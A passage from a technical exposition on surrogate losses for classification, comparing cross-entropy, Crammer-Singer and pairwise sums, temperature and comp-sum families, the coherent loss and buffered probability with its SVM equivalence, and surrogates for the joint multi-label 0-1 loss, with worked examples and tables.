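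| Model | Examples | Errors | Total cross-entropy | Total of pairwise logistic losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four with all wrong classes 3 behind, one with all 3 ahead | 1 | 6.68 | 29.19 |
| B | Five with one wrong class 1 ahead, eight 3 behind | 5 | 7.08 | 8.51 |
| C | Four with one wrong class 0.1 behind, eight 10 behind | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| D | Three with all wrong classes 10 behind, one with all 0.1 ahead | 1 | 2.39 | 6.70 |

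Minimising cross-entropy picks A, which makes one error, while minimising the sum picks B, which makes five. But on the second sample, the sum picks the model with no errors and cross-entropy doesn't. The tighter bound is a reason to prefer cross-entropy when the models can't fit every example, but it doesn't guarantee that cross-entropy will pick the model with fewer errors.

### The hard maximum loses calibration

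The Crammer-Singer loss looks even better in the first table, but it has a calibration problem. A multiclass surrogate is calibrated if, for any class probabilities, all scores that rank a less likely class first, or tie it with the most likely class, have a conditional risk that exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at least some fixed amount. Tewari and Bartlett (2007) showed in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* that a method can lose this property when it is extended from two classes to many.

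Suppose an input's three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all scores are equal, the Crammer-Singer loss is 1 whichever class is true, so the conditional risk is 1. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 correctly rank the first class highest, but they give a conditional risk of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

No other scores do better than a tie. Let the top class have probability η and lead the runner-up by d. Its loss is at least 1 − d, and the loss for every other class is at least 1 + d, so the conditional risk is at least

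η(1 − d) + (1 − η)(1 + d) = 1 + (1 − 2η)d.

Since η is at most 0.4, any lead makes the risk larger than 1. If the top two classes tie and the third is lower, the third class's loss exceeds 1 while the others stay at 1, so the risk again exceeds 1. The risk is therefore lowest only when all three scores are equal, so the minimum doesn't identify the best class. With scores of 0, 0.001 and 0, the classifier predicts the second class, and its excess error is 0.1 although its excess surrogate risk is only 0.0004.

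Changing the hinge to a logistic loss would not help, because the problem comes from taking the hard maximum. For any convex margin loss φ that never increases and has a negative slope at zero, the same argument shows that the risk of the hard maximum is at least ηφ(d) + (1 − η)φ(−d), which is at least φ(0) whenever η is at most 1/2.

Cross-entropy handles this input correctly. Its conditional risk is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the first class leads by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29 in log-probability. The lowest risk is 1.089, slightly below the ln 3 ≈ 1.099 for a three-way tie.

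The Crammer-Singer loss fails only when no class has a probability above 1/2. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) therefore treats near-ties as abstentions, which makes the failure harmless when the classifier is allowed to abstain. Calibration is also the wrong criterion for some data. Long and Servedio's *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* constructs linearly separable problems on which the Crammer-Singer method's error goes to 0 but a calibrated competitor's does not. When the classes are separable, every input has a class with probability 1, so the Crammer-Singer failure never arises.

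### Many sums are calibrated too

Cross-entropy's advantage over the hard maximum does not extend to every sum. The plain sum and cross-entropy both have the form F(Σⱼ φ(s_y − sⱼ)), where φ is differentiable, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, and F is smooth with a positive slope. The plain sum has F(v) = v, while cross-entropy has φ(u) = e^(−u) and F(v) = ln(1 + v).

Suppose class i is more likely than class k, but k has the higher score. Swapping their scores doesn't change the loss when a third class is true, because the sum treats all wrong classes alike. The swap gives i the smaller of their two losses and k the larger, so the conditional risk falls. If i and k have equal scores, we can raise i's score and lower k's by the same tiny amount. The changes in a third class's loss cancel, and the loss for i falls as fast as the loss for k rises. Since i is more likely, the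 risk falls. The best scores, where they exist, must therefore rank the classes by probability.

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, gave conditions for consistency that cover such sums. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, review the results and note that the ranking property also holds for an increasing function of the sum. Pairwise sums of logistic, exponential and Linear-Core losses are all calibrated. (The Linear-Core sum is calibrated even though its claimed linear bound fails with three classes.)

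With unrestricted models and unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy leads to the same model as minimising the sum of pairwise logistic losses. Under the logistic loss, the best margin between classes i and k is ln(ηᵢ/ηₖ), where ηᵢ is the probability of class i. Setting the score of each class i to ln ηᵢ achieves all these margins at once and also minimises cross-entropy.

The sum of pairwise hinge losses is not calibrated. With class probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, its conditional risk is lowest at scores of 1, 1 and 0, which tie the first two classes. The risk there is 1.75, compared with 1.80 at scores of 1, 0 and 0. The tie comes from the hinge loss's kink at a margin of 1, which is harmless with two classes. Here, the first two classes both have a margin of exactly 1 over the third. If the first score rises and the second falls by the same tiny amount, the loss for the first class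 falls at rate 2, but the loss for the second rises at rate 3. The risk increases because 0.35 × 3 is more than 0.4 × 2.

Even a sum of hinges can be repaired. Lee, Lin and Wahba require the scores to add up to zero and charge max(0, 1 + sⱼ) for each wrong class. Let wⱼ = max(0, 1 + sⱼ). The conditional risk is Σⱼ (1 − ηⱼ)wⱼ, and the wⱼ add up to at least K, so the lowest possible risk is K(1 − η_max), with all the weight on the likeliest class. For any other scores the excess risk is at least Σⱼ wⱼ(η_max − ηⱼ). The predicted class has the largest weight, which is at least 1, so

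excess error ≤ excess surrogate risk,

for any number of classes. This convex sum has a better transfer bound than cross-entropy, although it has kinks and, with ten tied scores, a value of 9.

### Temperature

A single parameter connects the smooth and hard maxima. Zhang, Dai and Jordan (2012), in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods*, start from the two-class hinge loss, which is the largest value of w(1 − u) for a weight w between 0 and 1. They add T times the entropy of the weight, a term that favours intermediate values over 0 and 1. The maximum then becomes

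T ln(1 + e^((1 − u)/T)).

They call T the temperature, by analogy with statistical mechanics. The loss is the smoothed hinge loss that Mahdavi and colleagues studied, with T = 1/γ. It exceeds the hinge loss by at most T ln 2. Dividing it by its value at u = 0 gives a tighter bound on the 0-1 loss, and this bound still approaches the hinge loss as T falls to 0.

Smoothing also lets us estimate the probability η, because the best score under the smoothed loss varies with η. The best hinge score is 1 for every η between 1/2 and 1, so η can't be estimated from it.

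Zhang, Jordan and colleagues (2009), in *Coherence Functions for Multicategory Margin-Based Classification Methods*, had already introduced a multiclass version that is closely related to the multinomial log-likelihood and approaches a multiclass hinge loss at zero temperature. Applying the entropy argument to weights over all K classes gives

T ln(1 + Σⱼ e^((1 − s_y + sⱼ)/T)),

which lies between the Crammer-Singer loss and that loss plus T ln K. The fixed margin of 1 is essential. Without it, changing T would only rescale the scores and the loss, and a model that can rescale its own scores would undo the change.

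The multiclass loss has the form F(Σⱼ φ), so it is calibrated at every positive temperature, although its limit is not. Minimising its conditional risk for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 shows how calibration fades:

| Loss | Lead of the likeliest class at the minimum | Least excess risk of ranking another class level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.288 | 0.0072 |
| T = 1 | 0.404 | 0.0130 |
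| T = 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.0095 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.0052 |
| T = 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| Crammer-Singer (T → 0) | 0 | 0 |

At low temperatures both figures shrink in proportion to T. A loss with T = 0.01 is calibrated in theory, but the guarantee rules out the wrong class only once training brings the excess risk below 0.0003. Lowering the temperature strengthens the transfer bound when there are two classes, but with three or more it can make the bound vacuous, because the limiting loss as T goes to 0 is not calibrated.

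### The comp-sum family

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, vary the outer function instead. Let v = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − s_y), the sum of the pairwise exponential losses. Their *comp-sum* losses (short for a function composed with a sum) are

((1 + v)^(1 − τ) − 1)/(1 − τ), with τ ≥ 0,

and ln(1 + v) at τ = 1. The slope of this function is (1 + v)^(−τ). Since 1 + v is one over the true class's probability p, the slope equals p^τ, so a larger τ gives less weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong. At τ = 0 the loss is the plain sum of exponentials, at τ = 1 it is cross-entropy, between 1 and 2 it is generalised cross-entropy with q = τ − 1, and at τ = 2 it is the expected error, 1 − p.

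In the table, E is the excess surrogate risk, and the third column gives the loss at ten tied scores after scaling it to bound the 0-1 loss:

| τ | Loss | Ten tied scores, scaled | Convex in the scores | Bound on the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of exponentials | 9 | Yes | √(2E) |
| 0.5 | – | 5.22 | Yes | √(2.12E) |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 3.32 | Yes | √(2E) |
| 1.7 | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 2.08 | No | √(2K^0.7 E) |
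| 2 | Expected error | 1.80 | No | KE |

Raising τ lowers the scaled loss when v is above 1 and raises it when v is below 1. For example, if all nine wrong classes score 3 below the correct class, the scaled loss is 0.45 for the sum of exponentials and 0.53 for cross-entropy. So although cross-entropy is a tighter bound than the sum of pairwise logistic losses, it is not always tighter than the sum of pairwise exponential losses.

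Cross-entropy (τ = 1) is the convex member of the family with the largest τ. For τ above 1, the loss levels off at 1/(τ − 1), and a convex function of the scores that is bounded above must be constant. Cross-entropy therefore grows more slowly on badly misclassified examples than any other convex member.

The bounds in the last column hold when the minimizability gaps are zero. For restricted sets of models, Mao and colleagues prove versions that include the gaps, if the set is complete and symmetric across classes. They also prove that no better transfer function exists for τ between 0 and 1.

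The number of classes does not appear in the cross-entropy bound. Suppose the model predicts class c although class a is most likely, and let M = η_a + η_c and t = η_a − η_c. The excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. It is smallest when the model assigns M/2 to each of a and c and the true probabilities to all other classes. The divergence is then Mψ(t/M), where ψ is the two-class logistic transfer function. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, this is at least ψ(t). The worst case has only two possible classes, so the two-class bound holds unchanged.

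The sum of pairwise logistic losses satisfies the same bound. The term comparing a with c has an excess risk of at least Mψ(t/M), and the other terms cannot offset it because one set of scores minimises the risk of every term. Replacing the sum with cross-entropy therefore tightens the direct bound on the error rate but does not change the worst-case guarantee on the excess error.

For τ above 1, the number of classes, K, does matter. With ten classes and an excess risk of 0.001, the bound on the excess error is 0.045 for cross-entropy, 0.10 for generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, and 0.01 for the expected error. The bound for the expected error grows in proportion to K. With 1,000 classes it is 1, which makes it uninformative, while the bound for cross-entropy is still 0.045.

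## Can one function of the whole sample bound the error rate more tightly than a sum?

Cross-entropy combines comparisons only within one example, and training then averages the results over the sample. *The Coherent Loss Function for Classification*, by Yang, Sim and Xu, instead looks for a single function of all N margins, u = (u₁, …, u_N), that bounds the error rate more tightly than any sum of convex surrogates. Whether the tighter bound leads to a better classifier depends mostly on whether the model can rescale its scores.

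### Five properties and the tightest bound

The paper starts from five properties of the error rate and requires the loss to share them:

1. The loss is 0 exactly when no margin is negative.
2. The loss is 1 when all margins are negative.
3. Raising margins never raises the loss.
4. The order of the examples does not matter.
5. Multiplying all margins by the same positive number changes nothing.

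The error rate has all five properties if a margin of zero counts as correct, but it is not *quasi-convex*. A function is quasi-convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The margins (−3, 1) and (1, −3) each give an error rate of 1/2, but their midpoint, (−1, −1), gives an error rate of 1. The paper calls a function a coherent classification loss if it has the five properties, is quasi-convex, and meets a technical condition on how it behaves at jumps.

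Among the coherent losses that bound the error rate from above, one is the smallest everywhere. This minimal coherent loss is the size of the largest group of examples whose total margin is negative, as a share of the sample. It can be calculated by sorting the margins from lowest to highest, counting how many can be added while the running total stays negative, and dividing that count by N.

For the margins (−1, 0.5, 2, 2), the running totals are −1, −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The second total is the last negative one, so the loss is 2/4 = 0.5. The true error rate is 0.25.

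The paper proves minimality with a dual representation, but a shorter argument also works. Suppose the t lowest margins have a negative total. Replacing each of them with their average, which is negative, gives at least t errors, so any loss that bounds the error rate is at least t/N at the new margins. The new margin vector is an average of reorderings of the old one, so an order-invariant, quasi-convex loss is at least as large at the old margins, and therefore at least t/N. In the example, averaging −1 and 0.5 gives (−0.25, −0.25, 2, 2), which has two errors, so no such bound can be below 0.5 at the original margins.

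This argument uses only order invariance and quasi-convexity. Dropping the other properties, including scale invariance, therefore does not allow a tighter bound.

### A hinge loss with a free scale

The minimal coherent loss changes in steps of 1/N, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For training, the paper uses a closely related function:

Φ(u) = min over γ > 0 of the average of max(0, 1 − uᵢ/γ).

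This is the average hinge loss after dividing all margins by a common scale γ, which is chosen to make the average as small as possible. (If the margins have a negative average, the value approaches 1 as γ grows but never reaches it, and Φ is defined as 1.)

For the margins (−1, 0.5, 2, 2), the best scale is γ = 2. The four terms are 1.5, 0.75, 0 and 0, so Φ = 2.25/4 = 0.5625. The ordinary hinge loss uses γ = 1 and averages (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

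Φ is never larger than the average of any non-increasing convex surrogate φ that bounds the 0-1 loss. To prove this, draw a tangent to φ at u = 0, and call its slope −k. Since φ is convex, it never falls below the tangent, and φ(0) ≥ 1, so φ(u) ≥ 1 − ku. Since φ is also non-negative,

φ(u) ≥ max(0, 1 − ku).

If k > 0, the right-hand side is the hinge loss with scale γ = 1/k. The average of φ is therefore at least the average hinge loss at that scale, which is at least Φ. If k = 0, φ is at least 1 everywhere, so its average is again at least Φ, which never exceeds 1.

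The squared loss rises again beyond u = 1, but the proof covers it too, because its slope at zero is negative. Φ is also strictly tighter than any fixed φ on some samples. For a single example with a positive margin, Φ is 0 because γ can be as small as the margin, but φ is close to or above 1 if the margin is small enough.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) had already used this tangent argument in a different field, in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. They studied optimisation problems in which a constraint must hold with at least a given probability, and looked for the tightest convex condition that guarantees this.

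With one example, Φ is the 0-1 loss, so it is quasi-convex but not convex. Rescaling the margins can still make training a convex problem. Let h = 1/γ and let the variables be sᵢ = huᵢ. The objective is then the average of max(0, 1 − sᵢ), which is convex. A convex constraint f(u) ≤ 0 becomes hf(s/h) ≤ 0, which is convex in s and h together. For example, a limit of C on the length of a weight vector w becomes a limit of hC on the length of hw.

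### Buffered probability

Φ has a second meaning, from risk management. *Buffered probability of exceedance*, by Mafusalov and Uryasev (2018), defines the buffered probability as the probability of a tail whose average equals a given threshold. Here the tail consists of the lowest margins and the threshold is zero. We add examples to the tail, starting with the lowest margin, until their total margin reaches zero, splitting the last example if necessary. In the example above, −1 and 0.5 add up to −0.5, and a quarter of the next example contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The tail contains 2.25 examples out of 4, so the buffered probability is 0.5625, the same as Φ.

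The two definitions always agree. As h rises, the sum of the terms max(0, 1 − huᵢ) changes at a rate of minus the total of all margins below γ = 1/h. The sum is therefore smallest when γ is the margin of the example that brings the running total to zero or above. At that γ, the sum equals the number of examples with margins below γ, minus the total of those margins divided by γ. Subtracting the quotient adds the fraction of the next example needed to bring the running total to zero.

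The minimal coherent loss counts only whole examples, and only those for which the running total is still below zero. If at least one margin is negative, this loss is therefore at most 1/N below Φ, and it never rises when Φ falls. If every available model makes a mistake and at least one has a positive average margin, a model that minimises Φ also minimises the minimal coherent loss.

A model that gives every example a score of zero has learned nothing, but its minimal coherent loss is 0 because no margin is negative. Its Φ is 1, because every term equals 1 whatever the scale. Norton and Uryasev (2018), in *Maximization of AUC and Buffered AUC in binary classification*, discuss the same problem for the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. They choose the version of buffered probability that, like Φ, gives the all-zero model the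 worst possible rating. The coherent-loss paper avoids the problem by subtracting a fixed amount a > 0 from every margin, so that a score of zero counts as an error.

### Smooth versions

Φ keeps the kink of the hinge loss. Replacing the hinge by the exponential loss gives a smooth relative:

min over h > 0 of the average of e^(−huᵢ).

Since (e^(−u))^h = e^(−hu), this is the same as raising each exponential loss to the power h before averaging. Each term is at least 1 when its margin is zero or less, so the average bounds the error rate for every h, and the h that minimizes the average gives the tightest of these bounds. Probability theorists call this a Chernoff bound.

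The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − hu)², can be treated in the same way. Kouri (2019), in *Higher-Moment Buffered Probability*, introduced a generalisation of buffered probability based on such powers, for problems where each evaluation of the objective is so expensive that non-smooth methods are impractical. For the margins (−1, 0.5, 2, 2), the bounds are:

| Loss | Average at h = 1 | Best h | Average at best h |
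|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.6250 | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
| Squared hinge | 1.0625 | 0.38 | 0.6689 |
| Logistic, divided by ln 2 | 0.7362 | 0.94 | 0.7355 |
| Exponential | 0.8989 | 0.55 | 0.7896 |

The hinge, squared hinge and exponential losses belong to one series, max(0, 1 − hu/p)^p. This is the hinge loss for p = 1 and, apart from the scale, the squared hinge loss for p = 2, and it approaches the exponential loss e^(−hu) as p grows. For any fixed h and u, it never decreases as p grows, so the bound gets looser at each step from the hinge to the exponential loss. The kink disappears as soon as p exceeds 1.

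Kouri also calculated buffered probabilities for a normal distribution. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, his values and the standard formulas for the other two losses give:

| Average margin | Error rate | Φ | Squared hinge, best h | Hinge, h = 1 | Exponential, best h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.399 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0580 | 0.0742 | 0.0833 | 0.135 |
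| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0035 | 0.0046 | 0.0085 | 0.011 |

Φ is about 2.4 to 2.6 times the error rate in all three rows. When the average margin is 2 or 3, the smooth squared hinge with a free scale is also tighter than the ordinary hinge loss. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities of Exceedance* (Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for averages of n independent quantities. Under certain conditions, as n grows, the probability that such an average exceeds a threshold shrinks at the same exponential rate as the corresponding buffered probability.

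In other applications, the looseness of the exponential version can lead to overly cautious solutions. In a portfolio problem where Nemirovski and Shapiro allowed a 5% risk of missing the target return, the exponential bound produced a portfolio with an actual risk of about 0.2%, so the target was unnecessarily low. The difference between the hinge and the squared hinge can be smaller. In an example from the Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization*, the hinge version achieved a revenue of 3.60 and the squared version 3.43. Both solutions met the constraints about 96% of the time on new samples, although 90% would have been enough.

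The exponential version is easier to compute when the uncertain quantity is a sum of independent random variables, because the expected value of the exponential is then a product of simpler expected values. *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012) builds a risk measure on the Chernoff bound and shows that this measure makes a broad class of otherwise intractable problems efficiently solvable. A classifier's training loss is an average over a finite sample, which is easy to compute for any of these losses, so the exponential's main advantage here is its smoothness.

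### The bound on excess error

The coherent-loss paper also bounds the excess error by applying the hinge loss's linear transfer bound at every scale. Dividing all scores by γ > 0 does not change any label, so the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk of the rescaled scores. This holds for every γ, so the excess error is at most the smallest of these excess risks.

The spam filter from the earlier sections has an excess error of 0.20, which the ordinary hinge loss bounds by 0.350. Dividing its scores of 1.5 and 0.5 by γ = 1.5 gives 1 and 1/3. The expected hinge loss is then 0.4 for messages with a link and 1.133 for the rest, for an average of 0.767. The lowest achievable hinge risk is 0.5, so the bound falls to 0.267.

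The paper says that Φ, calculated on the training sample, estimates this bound, but that is true only if the labels contain no noise, since the lowest achievable hinge risk is then zero. In the spam example, Φ would approach 0.767 on a large sample, whereas the bound on the excess error is 0.267. Minimising Φ still minimises an estimate of the bound, because the term missing from Φ depends on neither the model nor γ.

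### What happens with outliers

The paper presents resistance to outliers as an advantage of the coherent loss. Its example has 100 training points and two models. The better one has a margin of −1,000 on one point and 1,000 on the other 99, so its error rate is 1%. The worse one has margins alternating between 1 and −1, so its error rate is 50%. The average hinge loss is 10.01 for the better model and 1 for the worse one, so minimising it selects the worse one. Φ is 0.02 for the better model and 1 for the worse one. (The paper prints the scale that gives 0.02 as γ = 1/1000, but in this formula γ has to be 1,000.)

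The hinge loss fails here only because the better model's scores are so large. Dividing them by 1,000 leaves every predicted label unchanged. The margins become −1 and 1, and the average hinge loss is 0.02. If the scores can be rescaled, minimising the ordinary hinge loss also selects the better model.

An outlier does more harm when its margin is large in magnitude compared with the others. Suppose one point has a margin of −1,000 and the other 99 have margins of 1. The error rate is still 1%, but Φ is 1, its worst possible value. If one of N margins is −A and the rest are 1, Φ is (1 + A)/N, so it grows linearly with A until it reaches 1.

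Every other order-invariant, quasi-convex bound on the error rate has the same limitation. If one margin is −1,000 and the other 99 are each 1, their average is negative, so replacing every margin with the average produces 100 errors and an error rate of 1. This replacement cannot increase the bound, so the bound must be at least 1 on the original sample. A sum of sigmoid losses stays lower on this sample, but it is not quasi-convex.

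### When the scores can be rescaled

Many models can scale all their scores by any positive number. A linear classifier does this by scaling its weights and intercept, and a neural network by scaling the weights and biases of its last layer. If such a model has no limits on its weights, minimising Φ gives the same classifiers as minimising the ordinary hinge loss.

The proof rescales the scores. Minimising Φ means choosing scores and a positive scale γ that make the average of max(0, 1 − uᵢ/γ) as small as possible. The model can also produce the scores divided by γ, whose margins are uᵢ/γ, so this average is the ordinary average hinge loss of another set of scores from the same model. The two minimisation problems therefore have the same lowest value. Scores that minimise the hinge loss also minimise Φ, and scores that minimise Φ minimise the hinge loss after division by their best γ. This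 division doesn't change the predicted labels, because γ is positive.

The same substitution applies to the other losses with a free scale. Minimising the Chernoff bound gives the same classifiers as minimising the ordinary sum of exponential losses. The free scale matters when evaluating a fixed set of scores, but training already adjusts the scale of the model's scores.

We can count the training errors directly, so a surrogate that bounds them more tightly is useful only if it changes which model training selects. The equivalence concerns the minimisers, however, and gradient descent might take a different path to them, or stop at a different point, depending on the objective.

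Φ has a further drawback for a model that can fit every training example. It is zero whenever all margins are positive, so it does not favour large positive margins over small ones. The ordinary hinge loss is zero only when all margins are at least 1, and combined with a penalty on the weights, it favours boundaries far from the examples.

### The connection with support vector machines

In practice, support vector machines do penalise large weights, so they cannot rescale their scores for free. Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2017), in *Soft Margin Support Vector Classification as Buffered Probability Minimization*, show that buffered probability still leads back to the standard method. The standard soft-margin SVM finds weights w and an intercept b that minimise

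Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖,

where xᵢ is an example's feature vector, yᵢ is its label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many implementations use the squared norm, ‖w‖², instead.)

Norton and colleagues start from the signed distance between each example and the boundary, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖, which does not depend on the scale of the weights. They minimise the buffered probability that this distance is less than a target c. For a fixed scale γ, this means averaging

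max(0, 1 + c/γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/(γ‖w‖)).

Now divide w and b by γ‖w‖. The new weight vector has length 1/γ, so the scale disappears from the formula, and the problem becomes to minimise

Σᵢ max(0, 1 + c‖w‖ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The penalty on the weights has moved inside the hinge loss. For every c ≥ 0, there is a λ ≥ 0 for which the standard SVM produces the same boundary. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, every standard SVM also corresponds to some c ≥ 0.

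This follows from the conditions for a minimum. Each example has a weight βᵢ between 0 and 1, equal to 1 if its hinge loss is positive and 0 if its margin is more than sufficient. In the new problem, each unit of weight contributes c times the penalty's gradient with respect to w, so the two conditions match if λ = c Σᵢ βᵢ. The weight vectors then differ only by a positive factor.

The coherent-loss paper's SVM is a special case. It subtracts a from every margin and limits the length of w to C. After the change of variables, it minimises the average of max(0, 1 + ah − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) subject to ‖w‖ ≤ hC. A larger h can only increase the loss, so the best h is the smallest allowed value, ‖w‖/C, which gives Norton and colleagues' formula with c = a/C. Without further constraints, the coherent loss therefore produces a standard SVM boundary.

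This equivalence gives the SVM's settings a clearer meaning. The minimum of the standard SVM objective, divided by N, is the buffered probability that an example lies less than c from the boundary on the correct side. If an adversary moves an example a distance c towards the wrong side, the expression inside the hinge loss increases by c‖w‖. For instance, if blood pressure and weight measurements can each be off by 2 units, c = 2 protects against the worst case, provided the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights.

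Norton and colleagues also use a theorem by Takeda and Sugiyama (2008) to show that, with high probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the buffered probability on the training sample by at most a term that shrinks roughly as √(ln N/N). They state, however, that their main contribution is the equivalence, not a method with computational or generalisation benefits.

### When the scale is fixed

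The coherent loss can select a different model when something fixes the scale of the scores. Suppose a rule on the weights leaves only two candidates for four examples:

| Model | Margins | Errors | Average hinge loss | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | −0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.333 |

Minimising the hinge loss selects B, although A makes no errors. All margins are below 1, where the hinge loss is 1 − u, so its average depends only on the average margin. Multiplying all scores by 10 would reduce the average hinge loss to 0 for A and 0.5 for B, but the rule does not allow rescaling. Φ adjusts for scale without changing the scores.

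Such rules arise in practice. For example, a designer might limit a feature's weight to 0.001 because the feature comes from an unreliable source. *The Coherent Loss Function for Classification* tests constraints of this kind by requiring each of the first k weights to be at most T, with k ranging from zero to the total number of weights.

The experiments used five datasets from the public UCI repository: Breast Cancer, Ionosphere and Diabetes, which have two classes, and Wine and Iris, which have three. Half of each dataset was used for training, 20% for choosing settings and the rest for testing. The error rates are averages over 20 repetitions.

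The ordinary SVM made many more errors than the coherent version when the limit T was small, but the difference shrank as T grew. With T fixed at 0.1 or 0.3, the two methods performed similarly when the constraint covered few of the weights, and the coherent version did better when the constraint covered most of them. The paper shows these results only as curves.

The rescaling argument predicts this pattern. Without added constraints, both methods produce boundaries from the same family, so any difference must come from how the settings were chosen. An absolute limit on the weights prevents the ordinary SVM's weights from scaling freely, and the effect is stronger when the limit is tighter or covers more weights.

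The paper attributes the gains to the coherent loss approximating the error rate better. Keeping the ordinary sum of hinge losses, but replacing u by u/γ and choosing one value of γ on the validation data, would be simpler and might achieve much of the same gain. The experiments did not include that comparison.

For Wine and Iris, the margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores can be rescaled freely, minimising Φ with this margin gives the same classifiers as minimising the Crammer-Singer loss. The multiclass version therefore shares that loss's calibration problem on inputs where no class has a probability above 1/2.

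## What if an example counts as correct only when every task is right?

Suppose a program answers ten yes/no questions about each scanned invoice, and a clerk has to redo any invoice with a wrong answer, so one wrong answer is as bad as ten. The matching loss is the *joint 0-1 loss* (or subset 0-1 loss), which is 1 for an example if any task's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. A more lenient alternative is the average of the task errors, known in the multi-label literature as the Hamming loss.

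Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, write an example's joint loss as the largest of its T task errors. The joint loss is therefore at least the average task error and at most T times that average. With 20 tasks that are each wrong 1% of the time, the joint error is between 1%, if the mistakes all fall on the same examples, and 20%, if they never coincide. If the mistakes are independent, it is 18.2%.

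### Two tasks that pull apart

Take one input with two binary tasks. The labels are (+,+) with probability 0.4, (−,+) with probability 0.3 and (−,−) with probability 0.3.

| Prediction | Joint error | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Average task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| (−,+) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| (−,−) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| (+,−) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

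The best prediction for the average is (−,+), and the best for the joint loss is (+,+).

Minimizing the sum of the two cross-entropies gives (−,+). Each score appears in only one term of the sum, so each task's best score depends only on the probability of its own label. Task 1 is positive with probability 0.4 and task 2 with probability 0.7, so the best scores are ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Any other sum of calibrated margin losses, convex or not, gives the same signs, so reshaping each task's loss before adding cannot help.

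*Multi-Label Learning with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2024) credits Gao and Zhou (2011) with the summed surrogate that is consistent for the Hamming loss, and Dembczyński and colleagues (2012) with showing that it fails for the joint loss. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) explains that the best prediction under the joint loss is the most likely complete label vector, which the separate task probabilities do not identify when the labels depend on each other.

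Choosing the best label for each task separately can increase the joint error much more than in the example. Suppose (+,+) and (−,−) each have probability 0.495 and (−,+) has probability 0.01. The best label is − for task 1 and + for task 2, but predicting (−,+) gives a joint error of 0.99, while predicting either (+,+) or (−,−) gives 0.505.

With three tasks, the per-task choice can be a label vector that never occurs. Suppose exactly one of three labels is negative, each with probability 1/3. Every task is then positive with probability 2/3, so the per-task choice is (+,+,+). Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*, call such a prediction a hallucination. They prove that for every squared-loss surrogate they study that represents n possible outcomes with fewer than n − 1 scores, some distribution produces a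 hallucination. With two tasks, this can happen only when there is a tie, because two labels that each have probability above 1/2 must sometimes occur together.

### When the sum is good enough

The conflict disappears if the labels are independent given the input. The probability of a label vector is then the product of the probabilities of its individual labels, so choosing the more likely label for each task also gives the most likely vector.

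It also disappears if one label vector has a probability m above 1/2. Each label in that vector has a probability of at least m on its own task, so choosing the most probable label for each task gives the same vector. Nueve and colleagues prove that the squared loss is calibrated in this case for any number of tasks, and the argument above covers any sum of calibrated margin losses.

A bound on the joint excess error follows. Suppose the prediction differs from the likeliest vector on some task. The likelier label there has probability at least m, so the mistake costs at least 2m − 1 in excess error on that task. The joint excess error is at most m. Hence

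joint excess error ≤ m/(2m − 1) × total excess error over the tasks.

If m is at least 0.8 at every input, the factor is 4/3. It rises to 5.5 at m = 0.55 and grows without bound as m approaches 1/2. So when the input nearly determines the tasks' labels, there is little reason to use anything other than the sum, at least if the model is flexible enough to fit them.

### Two convex alternatives

The smooth maximum that turns pairwise losses into cross-entropy can also combine tasks. With logistic task losses ℓₜ and margins uₜ it is

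ln(1 + Σₜ (e^(ℓₜ) − 1)) = ln(1 + Σₜ e^(−uₜ)).

This smooth maximum is convex in the scores. As with classes, dividing it by ln 2 gives a tighter bound on the joint 0-1 loss than the scaled sum does. With ten tasks and all scores at zero, the scaled sum is 10 and the scaled smooth maximum is 3.46.

It still gets the example wrong. For scores a and b, its conditional risk is

0.4 ln(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^a + e^(−b)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^a + e^b),

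which is smallest near a = −0.18 and b = 0.60, so the prediction is again (−,+). The preference is weaker than before. Requiring a ≥ 0 raises the lowest risk by about 0.003 for the smooth maximum and by 0.020 for the sum.

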